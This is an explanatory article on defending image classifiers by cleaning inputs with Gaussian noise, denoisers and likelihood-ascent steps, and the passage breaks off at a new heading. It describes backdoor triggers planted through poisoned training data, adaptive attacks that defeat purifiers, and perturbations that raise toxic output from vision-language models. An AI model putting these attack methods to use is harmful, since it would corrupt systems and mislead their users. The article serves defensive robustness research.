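# Cleaning a classifier's input at test time with Gaussian noise and likelihood-ascent steps

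## Adversarial perturbations, backdoor triggers and the idea of cleaning the input

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". The program receives the picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. Most classifiers today are neural networks, whose weights come from training on many labelled examples. The network gives each label a probability and returns the most probable one. Such classifiers can be very accurate on ordinary pictures and still fail on pictures that someone has deliberately altered. Input purification methods try to undo the alteration just before the picture reaches the classifier, without changing the classifier. The alteration may be an adversarial perturbation or a backdoor trigger, and the evidence on the two differs enough that they need separate treatment.

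### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make the classifier err. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a hardly perceptible change could make a network misclassify an image, and that the same change could fool another network trained on different data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) called such changes "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". Random changes of the same size seldom alter the label. The attacker instead computes how the classifier's loss (a number that grows as its answer gets worse) depends on each pixel value, changes the pixels to raise the loss, and repeats.

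"Small" needs an exact meaning. Let x be the image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and δ the perturbation. The attack succeeds if the classifier gives x + δ a wrong label while the size of δ stays within a limit ε and x + δ is still a valid image. Researchers mostly measure size in one of two ways:

- the largest change to any single pixel value, written ‖δ‖∞;
- the Euclidean length, written ‖δ‖₂, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes.

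The standard test case is CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, with a limit of 8/255 on the largest change to any colour value. Image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move each one by at most eight steps, or about 3% of the range. An image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and moving all of them by the full amount gives a change with a Euclidean length of about 1.74. The usual Euclidean limit on the same images is stricter, at 0.5, which allows a little over two steps per value if the change is spread evenly.

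On the *RobustBench* (2020) leaderboard, a standard network correctly labels 94.78% of unaltered test images but 0.0% of those attacked with perturbations of up to 8/255.

### Backdoor triggers

A backdoor trigger is a pattern that makes a poisoned classifier output the attacker's chosen label. The attacker inserts altered examples into the training data, typically ordinary pictures with the pattern added and the chosen label attached. The classifier learns to associate the pattern with that label while still learning its normal task from the rest of the data. After training, the attacker only has to add the pattern to a picture to get the chosen label.

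Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed that the pattern can be as small as one pixel. They poisoned a handwritten-digit classifier to give the attacker's label when a bright pixel appeared in the bottom right corner. Its error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and it failed to give the attacker's label to at most 0.09% of the triggered digits. In a traffic-sign system, a yellow square the size of a Post-it note caused 90.3% of stop signs to be classified as speed-limit signs. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, the system classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

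A trigger can also cover the whole picture faintly. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues mixed a second image k, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon, into a photograph x using the formula αk + (1 − α)x, where α sets how strongly the second image shows through. When they hid 115 such pictures in a face-recognition training set of about 600,000, the trained model gave the attacker's label to more than 80% of faces carrying the trigger.

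Gu and colleagues distinguished adversarial inputs from backdoors by calling them "bugs in non-malicious models". An adversarial perturbation exploits a model that nobody has tampered with, and the attacker usually computes a new one for each image. With a backdoor, the attacker trains the model to respond to a trigger, and one pattern works on many images. Universal perturbations are an intermediate case. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes them as single patterns that fool an untampered classifier on most images. Backdoor attacks still differ in the access they require. According to NIST, they are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data.

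Triggers and adversarial perturbations also differ in size, which matters for any method that relies on noise to mask the alteration. Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026), in *SemPurify*, tested triggers on 32-by-32 images that included a 2-by-2 pixel patch and a noise pattern blended in at α = 0.2. The patch covers only four of 1,024 pixels but can change them completely, so its Euclidean length can be up to 3.5. The blend can shift any value by up to 51/255, more than six times the usual limit for adversarial perturbations, though a viewer may hardly notice it.

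### Cleaning the input at test time

Input purification means altering an input at test time to remove a perturbation or trigger before passing it to an unchanged classifier. The procedure, called a purifier, usually relies on a generative model, which is trained to capture what normal pictures look like, although *ZeroPur* (2024) describes a purifier that uses only the classifier itself. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) sets the goal that the classifier should give the purified picture the label it would have given the clean one, so a purifier does not have to recover the original picture exactly.

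The main alternative defence against perturbations is adversarial training, which changes the classifier instead of cleaning the input. Developers generate perturbed images throughout training and teach the network their correct labels. This makes the network more robust but tends to reduce its accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models published between 2018 and 2024 with ordinary ones. On clean images, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or similar design. The most robust model correctly labelled 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of images attacked at 8/255, while the best ordinary classifier reached 99.5% on clean images. An adversarially trained network may also remain vulnerable to attacks unlike those in its training.

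Detection rejects suspicious-looking inputs without changing the classifier or the image. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that a perturbation size of 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors catch nearly all images attacked at that size with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. However, NIST cites work that bypassed ten detection methods and later work showing that detection is as hard as building a defence. Rejecting an input also leaves the user without an answer they may have needed.

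A developer can instead defend against backdoors by cleaning the training set, so that the classifier never learns the trigger. *DataElixir* (2023) adds noise to training images and removes it with a generative model, much as a test-time purifier does. Only someone who controls the training can do this, whereas a user who has downloaded a finished model can still purify its inputs. The word "purification" often causes confusion. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024), for instance, "backdoor purification" means repairing the poisoned model without changing the inputs.

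Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, point out that input purification makes no assumptions about the form of the attack or about the classifier, so it can protect an existing classifier against threats its makers did not foresee. Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, add that the purifier can be trained without labels. In practice, choosing the purifier's settings, above all the amount of noise, still requires guessing how large the alteration will be. Purification also slows classification. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, examined seven purification methods and found that they made it between 4 and 518 times slower.

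### Four measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the classifier labels correctly after purification. It shows how much harm a purifier does when the input has no adversarial perturbation or backdoor trigger to remove.

Robust accuracy is the share of adversarially perturbed inputs that the classifier labels correctly after purification. The figure means little unless the attack and the limit on perturbation size are also reported. Croce and colleagues explain that the measured value is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a better attack might find perturbations that the one used missed.

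Backdoor research uses two further measures. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's label, and poison accuracy is the share that receive their true label after purification. The two need not add up to 100%, as the invented figures below show. Each row covers the same 100 triggered images, none of which truly belongs to the attacker's class.

| | Attacker's label | True label | Some other wrong label |
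|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 98 | 2 | 0 |
| Purifier A | 3 | 90 | 7 |
| Purifier B | 3 | 42 | 55 |

Both purifiers cut the attack success rate from 98% to 3%. With purifier A, the classifier works again and reaches a poison accuracy of 90%. Purifier B breaks the link between trigger and label, but it damages the pictures so much, or leaves so much of the trigger behind, that the classifier gets most of them wrong. Even a purifier that turned every picture grey would bring the attack success rate to zero, provided the classifier did not assign the attacker's label to grey pictures.

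Real results can resemble those of purifier B. Yu and colleagues applied *DataElixir* at test time to a poisoned traffic-sign classifier whose trigger was a small patch. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 2.49% and clean accuracy was 94.38%, but poison accuracy was only 41.73%. Without that last figure, the problem would seem solved. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* follows earlier backdoor work in reporting the first two metrics.

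With no purifier, Yu and colleagues report an attack success rate of 100% and a poison accuracy of 10% for the same CIFAR-10 classifier. The two add up to more than 100% because some test images belong to the attacker's target class, so the attacker's label is correct for them.

### Three attackers

How well a purifier appears to work against perturbations depends heavily on what the attacker knows.

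The weakest attacker ignores the purifier. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) tests several purifiers against such an attack. It first computes perturbations of up to 4/255 on 1,024 photographs against the classifier alone, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to 0%, and then passes the altered photographs through the purifiers. Because these perturbations were not designed to survive purification, a good result shows only that a purifier can disrupt an attack that doesn't account for it.

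A stronger attacker can query the whole system, including the purifier, without seeing inside it. This can be enough to mount an attack whether the system returns a confidence score for each label or only the label itself. NIST notes that recent methods fool ordinary classifiers with typically under 1,000 queries. A purifier that adds random noise increases the number of queries needed, since the same picture may get different answers on different tries.

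Croce and colleagues assume the strongest attacker in their tests, one who has the parameters of the classifier and of any generative model and knows how the purifier works, but cannot see the state of the random number generator. This attacker knows how much noise the purifier will add but not its exact values, and so looks for a perturbation that succeeds on average over many draws. An attack designed with knowledge of both the classifier and the purifier is called an adaptive attack. Few real attackers will know this much, but testing against one who does is still useful because these details may not stay secret, and because many early robustness figures fell sharply once researchers ran better adaptive attacks.

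A backdoor attacker must choose the trigger pattern before the classifier is trained, so knowing about the purifier helps mainly in choosing one that is likely to survive it.

### Likelihood, score and generative models

A purifier uses a generative model of what clean images look like. The model learns a probability density p(x) over all possible images from a large collection of examples. The value of p(x) for a given image is the image's likelihood. A well-trained model gives a high likelihood to images that resemble its training data and a very low one to television static, for example. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which adversarial examples lay mainly in low-probability regions. If that holds, moving an image towards higher likelihood should tend to undo the attack.

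The score, which is the gradient of log p(x) with respect to x, gives the direction of that move. For a CIFAR-10 image, it is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each pixel value, showing which way and how strongly to change that value. When x is a single number and p is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, the score is (μ − x)/s², which points towards the mean and grows in size with the distance from it. A likelihood-ascent step replaces x with x plus a small multiple of the score.

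Working with the score also avoids the need to normalize p(x). Yoon and colleagues use a model in which p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z, where the energy E(x) is the output of a neural network and Z is a constant that makes the total probability equal one. Computing Z is infeasible because it requires integrating over every possible image. But Z does not depend on x, so it vanishes from the gradient of log p(x), and the score is −∇E(x). A network can also be trained to estimate the score directly, by learning to predict the direction from noisy images back to the originals. Diffusion models, the generative models behind most recent purifiers, learn this way at many noise levels and produce new images by starting from pure noise and gradually removing it.

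The likelihood p(x) does not include class labels. A generative model trained only on images can assign a higher likelihood to a blurred picture of a cat when its edges are sharpened, but that likelihood does not measure whether the result still shows a cat.

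## What Gaussian noise does to a perturbation

Many purifiers begin by adding Gaussian noise, which means adding to each pixel value a separate random number drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The noise changes how a classifier responds to a perturbed image, but the usual justification for adding it, that it is much larger than the perturbation, explains this change poorly. Yoon and colleagues, for example, write that noise can "screen out" a relatively small perturbation, and Nie and colleagues write that perturbations will be "washed out" as the noise increases.

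### Noisy images with and without the perturbation

A perturbation δ that changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image x by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74. Yoon and colleagues add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25, which has a typical length of σ√3,072, or about 13.9, eight times that of the perturbation. But the noise is spread over 3,072 independent directions, so it typically moves the image by only 0.25 along any one of them. Along the direction of δ, the perturbation is therefore about seven times as large as the noise.

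The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are, makes this precise. The distributions to compare are N(x, σ²I), which describes noisy versions of the clean image, and N(x + δ, σ²I), which describes noisy versions of the perturbed one. Their KL divergence is the average, over noisy clean images z, of the logarithm of the first density divided by the second. Both densities have the same normalizing constant, which cancels and leaves

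log ratio = (‖z − x − δ‖² − ‖z − x‖²) / 2σ².

Since z = x + ε, where ε is the noise, the numerator equals ‖ε − δ‖² − ‖ε‖², or ‖δ‖² − 2δ·ε. The noise has mean zero, so the last term averages to zero, and

KL = ‖δ‖² / 2σ².

*CLIPure* (2025) uses the same formula for Gaussians of equal spread. In the CIFAR-10 case, it gives 1.74² / (2 × 0.25²), or about 24 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), compared with zero for identical distributions.

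Suppose an observer knows x and δ, receives one noisy image, and must decide whether it contains the perturbation. The observer subtracts x and measures how far the remainder extends in the direction of δ. The result has a standard deviation of 0.25 around a mean of 0 without the perturbation, or 1.74 with it. With a threshold halfway between these means, the observer errs about once in 4,000 images. Even if σ were 1.74, which is more than the full range from black to white, the observer would still be right 69% of the time. Smaller perturbations are harder to detect. At the usual Euclidean limit of 0.5, noise at σ = 0.25 leaves a divergence of 2 nats, and the observer errs about one time in six.

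A classifier isn't given x or δ, so its task is harder than the observer's. Nie and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the distributions of clean and perturbed images falls steadily as the noise grows. This supports adding noise, but the theorem doesn't imply that the divergence gets close to zero while the picture is still recognizable. The classifier can also be fooled without being given δ, because the attacker chose δ for its effect on that classifier.

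If a classifier separates two classes with a flat boundary, its most common answer over many noisy copies of an image is the same as its answer without noise. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) considers this case. The noise is symmetric, so most copies fall on the same side of the boundary as the image itself, whatever the value of σ, and a perturbation that crosses the boundary still succeeds. Noise can help only where the boundary is less regular, for instance where δ has moved the image into a small pocket of wrong answers and most noisy copies land outside it. Even then, the noise disrupts what the classifier responds to without removing the perturbation from the image.

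### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns this disruption into a guarantee. The method classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the commonest label. Others had proposed it with looser guarantees before Cohen and colleagues proved the tightest one possible. Let pA be the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the commonest label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

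R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can change the commonest label. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. R is the certified radius.

The proof is easiest to follow with two labels. Adding δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The defender knows only that the classifier gives label A to a share pA of the original cloud. Among all classifiers that do so, the one most vulnerable to δ has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. For that classifier, the share of copies with label A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ gives the area under the standard normal curve to the left of a point. The share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA), which is the value of R when pB = 1 − pA. The ratio ‖δ‖/σ also determined how often the observer was wrong. The guarantee therefore depends on how much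 the two clouds overlap, and it does not require the noise to hide δ.

With pA = 0.99, pB = 0.01 and σ = 0.25, R is about 0.58. That covers every perturbation of Euclidean length 0.5, but not every change of 8/255 per pixel value, which can reach a length of 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image. A perturbation of length 0.58 spread evenly over the image changes each value by less than 3/255. Certifying a radius of 1.74 at the same noise level would require the classifier to mislabel no more than about two noisy copies in a trillion.

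Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label and another 100,000 to find a value that pA almost certainly exceeds. If that value is below one half, the method abstains. The chance of certifying a radius that is too large is at most 0.1% per image. Because pA is estimated from samples, the largest radius the method can certify is a little under 4σ, or just under 1.0 at σ = 0.25, even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label. On 2019 hardware, certification took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for one from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Returning a label without a radius took only 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 copies, although the method abstained on 12% of the images.

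The guarantee suits Euclidean limits much better than per-pixel ones. For an image with d values, the certified per-pixel change is the Euclidean radius divided by √d, as *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) explains. Changing the type of noise would not help much, because *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that the per-pixel radius shrinks at least this fast as d grows for a broad class of noise distributions. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) shows that any noise able to guarantee a fixed per-pixel radius for every classifier must grow with the number of pixels, until it overwhelms the image.

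Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures also tolerate more noise, because averaging neighbouring pixels cancels part of it. Doubling a picture's height and width lets a defender double both σ and R. But √d doubles too, so the per-pixel radius stays the same.

The theorem holds for any function that turns a noisy image into a label, including a purifier followed by a classifier. Yoon and colleagues interpret their own purifier this way. But the guarantee applies only when the system takes a vote over many noisy copies, and most purifiers clean the image once. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) exclude certified methods from their tests of purifiers on the grounds that the guarantees cover only small Euclidean changes and need thousands of samples per input.

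### Why ordinary classifiers fail on noisy images

A large certified radius requires a classifier that labels noisy copies of an image correctly almost every time, which classifiers trained on clean images don't do. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) applied randomized smoothing to an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier without changing anything else. Its accuracy on unattacked images fell to about 10%, the same as random guessing among ten classes. A classifier trained on noisy images reached 77%.

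Cohen and colleagues explain the failure geometrically. In high dimensions, nearly all noisy copies of an image lie far from the original. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, the distance is about 13.9, which puts the copies in a region with no training examples. A purifier that only adds noise can therefore do more harm than the attack.

One remedy is to add noise to the training images. Cohen and colleagues do this with the same σ as at test time, and find that a mismatch lowers certified accuracy, especially if the training noise is weaker than the test noise. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the method labels correctly and certifies to at least that radius. Training on noisy images changes the classifier, so it is not input purification.

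The alternative is to put a denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier, which Salman and colleagues call denoised smoothing. The system adds noise, the denoiser removes as much of it as it can, and the classifier labels the result. The system repeats this with many draws of noise and returns the most common label. They trained a separate denoiser for each noise level. Training it to preserve the classifier's label for the clean image worked better than training it only to reproduce the original pixels. The method also worked without access to the classifier's parameters, and Salman and colleagues applied it to commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

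Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a publicly available diffusion model as the denoiser, with no further training. Diffusion models already cover many noise levels, so the researchers only had to select the step that matched their σ. They denoised each noisy copy in a single step, and classifiers were more accurate on these images than on images denoised gradually. They suggest that this is because each step of gradual denoising adds fresh noise, which destroys information about the original.

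The table compares the approaches at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. Each cell gives accuracy on unattacked images, followed by certified accuracy.

| Approach | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no denoiser (2020) | 9% / 3% | 12% / 4% |
| Noise in training (2019) | 66% / 43% | 67% / 49% |
| Specially trained denoiser (2020) | 62% / 41% | 60% / 33% |
| Ready-made diffusion model (2022) | 88% / 63% | 83% / 71% |

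Better denoising explains only part of the last improvement, because Carlini and colleagues also used much stronger classifiers trained on extra data. Their advantage disappeared at larger radii. At a radius of 3.0 on ImageNet, they certified 13.1% of images, while the best specially trained classifier exceeded 20%.

Salman and colleagues stress that their denoisers are meant to remove only the Gaussian noise that the defender has added, not the adversarial perturbation. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) shows that one-step denoising turns a clean image x into x + σ(ε − ε̂), where ε is the added noise (now scaled to a standard deviation of 1) and ε̂ is the denoiser's estimate of it. For a perturbed image x + δ, the same calculation gives x + δ + σ(ε − ε̂). A denoiser that estimated the noise perfectly would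 therefore return the perturbed image with δ intact. The certificate comes from the vote over many noisy copies, and the denoiser is used to make each vote accurate.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly refined this method. Hedayatnia and colleagues found that the error term σ(ε − ε̂) grows with the noise level and can push denoised images away from the kind the classifier was trained on. They search for the noise that causes the most damaging errors and train the classifier on the resulting images. They report the highest certified accuracy to that date on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but their approach requires changing the classifier.

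Other researchers vary the treatment from one input to the next. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) emphasize in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that no single σ works well for both small and large radii, so they train an additional model to choose σ for each image. Because an attacker might try to manipulate that choice, they also apply randomized smoothing to the additional model and certify only the smaller of the two resulting radii. On CIFAR-10, this gave relative improvements of 15.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 20.0% at 0.75 over earlier methods with input-dependent noise, but classification took about 60% more computation than with standard smoothing. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) instead adapt the denoising process to the input, and report gains in both certified and ordinary accuracy on ImageNet.

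The computation needed for sampling is also falling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) approximates mathematically how noise passes through the network, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. Rival methods use no noise. They build networks that limit how fast the output can change as the input changes, so a single run gives a certificate, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe in *Lipschitz Thinking*. Such networks used to perform poorly on ImageNet, but *LipNeXt* (2026) scaled them to billions of parameters and improved on earlier ones by 8% at a radius of 1.

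The original procedure is still in use. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (November 2026) trains with noise at σ = 0.25 and computes the radius with the formula of Cohen and colleagues. The certified radii are also still small per pixel. Sun and colleagues report ImageNet results up to a radius of 1.5, which is just under 1/255 per value when spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

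### Noise in vision-language models

Models other than classifiers are also sensitive to noise. In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) tested models that take a picture and a text prompt and reply in text. They added noise at σ = 0.1 to the pictures and measured answer quality on MM-Vet, a set of questions about images. They also gave the models prompts chosen to provoke offensive text and counted the replies that an automatic filter rated as toxic.

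| Model | MM-Vet score, clean | MM-Vet score, noisy | Toxic replies, clean | Toxic replies, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 59.9 | 54.4 | 50.5% | 57.2% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 33.0 | 31.3 | 57.7% | 60.1% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 26.7 | 24.0 | 34.8% | 44.1% |

The loss of quality is modest compared with the collapse of the CIFAR-10 classifier, but that classifier was tested on much smaller images, mostly with stronger noise. The rise in toxic replies is more surprising, because nobody designed the noise to cause it. Wang and colleagues found the same effect in four newer models. Noise at 70/255 (about 0.27) raised the share of toxic replies by 3.1 percentage points in LLaMA-3.2-Vision-11B and by 12.1 points in Ivy-VLM-3B. All seven are small open models, and newer ones have since replaced them.

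Training on noisy pictures helped here too. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the three original models on a mixture of general and safety-related examples, adding noise to 70% of the pictures. In MiniGPT-4, the share of toxic replies fell to 16.0% with clean pictures and 16.5% with noisy ones. The safety examples probably explain much of the drop, so the gap between clean and noisy pictures is a better measure of the noise training's effect. That gap shrank from 9.3 points to 0.5 in MiniGPT-4 and from 6.7 to 4.6 in InternVL2.

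They then attacked MiniGPT-4 with adversarial perturbations and cleaned the pictures with the purifier of Nie and colleagues, which adds noise and then denoises. Before the fine-tuning, perturbations of up to 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255 raised the share of toxic replies from 34.8% for clean pictures to 53.6%, 59.4% and 67.2%. Light purification lowered all three to about 45%, close to the 44.1% with noise alone. The purifier had removed most of the perturbation's extra harm, but the model still responded as if to a noisy picture. With the fine-tuned model, the same purification reduced toxic replies from 53.7% to 13.6% at 32/255.

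Wang and colleagues conclude that light purification turns the perturbation into something like Gaussian noise, because the differences between purified and clean pixel values follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution. But this distribution pools all the pixels, so it doesn't show whether the pattern of δ is still present. The attacker also computed these perturbations without accounting for the purifier.

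## Moving the input towards higher likelihood

Gaussian noise moves an image in a random direction, whatever the image shows. A likelihood-ascent step follows the score of a generative model instead, replacing the image x with

x + α∇log p(x),

where the step size α is a small positive number. A purifier takes a set number of these steps and passes the result to the classifier. All the experiments described below concern adversarial perturbations, not backdoor triggers.

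### Ascent with and without noise

To see what a step does to a perturbation, suppose that the density around a picture is a bell curve in every direction. The curve is narrow (standard deviation s = 0.01) in directions that make a picture look unnatural, such as added speckle, and wide (s = 0.5) in directions in which real pictures differ, such as brightness. Each step multiplies the picture's distance from the mean in each direction by 1 − α/s². With α = 0.00005, that factor is 0.5 in the narrow direction and 0.9998 in the wide one. After ten steps, 0.1% of the distance remains in the narrow direction and 99.8% in the wide one.

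Likelihood ascent removes the part of a perturbation that makes the picture look unnatural and leaves the part that resembles ordinary variation. It can also remove real but unusual details, because the score doesn't distinguish them from a perturbation.

Taking too many steps does harm, because ascent without noise climbs to a peak of p(x), which may not look like a typical picture. In a Gaussian distribution over 3,072 independent values, each with a standard deviation of 1, the density is highest at the mean, yet nearly all samples lie about 55 units away from it. *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl et al., 2019) makes the general point that a picture can have a high density and still almost never be sampled, if the density falls off steeply around it.

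Langevin dynamics deals with this problem by adding fresh noise at every step:

x ← x + α∇log p(x) + √(2α) z,

where z is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The gradient pulls the picture towards likely images, while the noise keeps it from settling on a peak. After enough small steps, the result is a random sample from p(x). Such a sample no longer depends on the starting picture, so the perturbation has gone, but so has everything the picture showed. A purifier that uses Langevin dynamics has to stop somewhere in between.

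### Energy-based models

Early purifiers of this kind used energy-based models, in which p(x) is proportional to exp(−E(x)), so a step needs only the gradient of the energy E. Training is harder because it must lower the energy of real pictures relative to that of all other possible pictures. The usual method draws pictures from the model by Langevin sampling and raises their energy, while lowering the energy of the training pictures. This is often unstable. Grathwohl and colleagues report that their training runs regularly diverged and had to be restarted with different settings.

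They also showed that every classifier already contains an energy-based model. A classifier computes one number for each label y, called a logit and written f_y(x), and converts the logits into probabilities by dividing exp(f_y(x)) by the sum of these exponentials over all labels. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so ordinary training doesn't fix the overall level of the logits. Grathwohl and colleagues use that level to represent the likelihood, by defining

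E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_y(x)),

with the sum running over all labels. A classifier with two labels gives the first a probability of 98% whether its logits are 5 and 1 or 9 and 5. Under this definition, however, the second picture is about 55 times as likely as the first.

In an ordinary classifier this level carries little information, so they trained a network both to classify pictures and to model their likelihood. It reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.8% for a standard network of similar design. They proposed running a few sampling steps from each input to move it to a nearby point of higher probability and so undo any attack. In their tests, robustness increased with the number of steps, up to ten, the most they could feasibly test. But even without these steps, the network was more robust than a standard one, so part of the gain came from changing the classifier.

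### Long-run sampling

Ten steps were far too few for an unchanged classifier. *Stochastic Security* (Hill, Mitchell and Zhu, 2020) placed a separate energy-based model in front of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and varied the number of Langevin steps. The table shows the results when the attacker computes perturbations of up to 8/255 against the classifier alone.

| Langevin steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
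|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.30% | 0.00% |
| 10 | 95.86% | 0.01% |
| 1,500 | 84.12% | 78.91% |

With 100 steps or fewer, they found almost no robustness against an adaptive attack either. The amount of noise may explain part of this. Each step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Without the gradient, 100 steps would add noise with a total σ of 0.10, and 1,500 steps about 0.39, which is more than the 0.25 that Yoon and colleagues add all at once.

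Running so many steps requires a model whose pictures stay realistic throughout. Most energy-based models of the time produced good pictures after about 100 steps, but after many more the pictures became oversaturated and an ordinary classifier could not label them. Hill and colleagues solved this by training first with Adam, a popular optimizer that quickly produces realistic short runs, and then with plain stochastic gradient descent at a low learning rate, which gradually made the long runs realistic too. They also tried 1,500 steps with Grathwohl and colleagues' network, which produces oversaturated pictures in long runs. Its clean accuracy fell to 75.5%, and its robust accuracy was only 23.8%.

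They attribute the method's success to sampling erasing different features at different speeds. A Langevin run stays among images of one class for a long time before crossing to another, so it can remove the perturbation while the image still shows, say, a horse. If the run continued indefinitely, it would jump between classes and lose the original label.

Hill and colleagues then used an adaptive attack. The attacker runs the picture through the purifier, computes gradients as if the purifier had left it unchanged, and averages them over 15 runs to reduce the effect of the noise. Robust accuracy fell from 78.91% to 54.90%. Adversarially trained classifiers in their comparison scored between 45.8% and 62.5%, so 54.90% was competitive in 2020 for a classifier with no special training.

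The true figure may be lower. Croce and colleagues warn that this approximation of the gradient can be weak when a purifier takes many steps. Hill and colleagues themselves argue that their sampling is slightly chaotic, which makes small changes to the input grow and leaves the attacker's gradients uninformative. The method was also slow. Purifying 100 pictures once took about 13 seconds, and the final decision on each picture averaged 150 such runs. Testing the whole CIFAR-10 test set took two and a half days on four graphics cards.

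### Likelihood maximization with a diffusion model

Diffusion models are easier to train than energy-based models and give a usable estimate of the likelihood. The estimate comes from the task they are trained on. The model receives a picture x with noise ε added at level t, written x_t, and predicts the noise. If ε̂(x_t, t) is the prediction, then

log p(x) ≥ −E[w_t ‖ε̂(x_t, t) − ε‖²] + C,

where E is the average over noise levels and draws of noise, w_t is a weight for each level, and C is a small constant. The right-hand side is a lower bound on the log-likelihood. A picture gets a high bound if the model can accurately predict noise added to it.

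*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) purifies a picture by changing its pixels to reduce this prediction error. It takes five steps and estimates the gradient at each from one random noise level and one draw of noise. Unlike purifiers that add noise and then denoise, it uses the noise only to compute the gradient, so the picture that reaches the classifier never contains it.

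They also limit the change in each pixel value to 8/255 from the input. Since the attacker in their main test has the same limit, the original picture is always within this limit. A smaller limit left pictures in the region where the classifier errs, and a larger one risked turning them into pictures of another class. Choosing the best limit therefore requires knowing roughly how large the attacker's perturbation is.

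The table gives their results on 512 CIFAR-10 pictures. Besides purifying inputs for an ordinary classifier, they used the diffusion model itself as a classifier. It tries each label and returns the one that lets it predict the noise most accurately.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Robust accuracy, Euclidean 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent, then ordinary classifier | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% |
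| Diffusion model as classifier, no ascent | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% |
| Ascent, then diffusion model as classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% |

Ascent more than doubled the diffusion classifier's robust accuracy at 8/255 but lowered its accuracy on clean pictures by 3.7 points. The attacker again computed gradients as if the purifier had left the picture unchanged. Exact gradients need so much memory that Chen and colleagues could test them only with a single ascent step, combined with the diffusion classifier. In that test, robust accuracy was only 0.4 points lower with exact gradients than with the approximation. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the approximation is as good for five steps.

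The success on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to larger images. In *CLIPure*'s experiments, the same method reached only 18.7% robust accuracy on ImageNet, even though the perturbation limit was half as large, at 4/255. Clean accuracy was 69.7%.

### Ascent on embeddings

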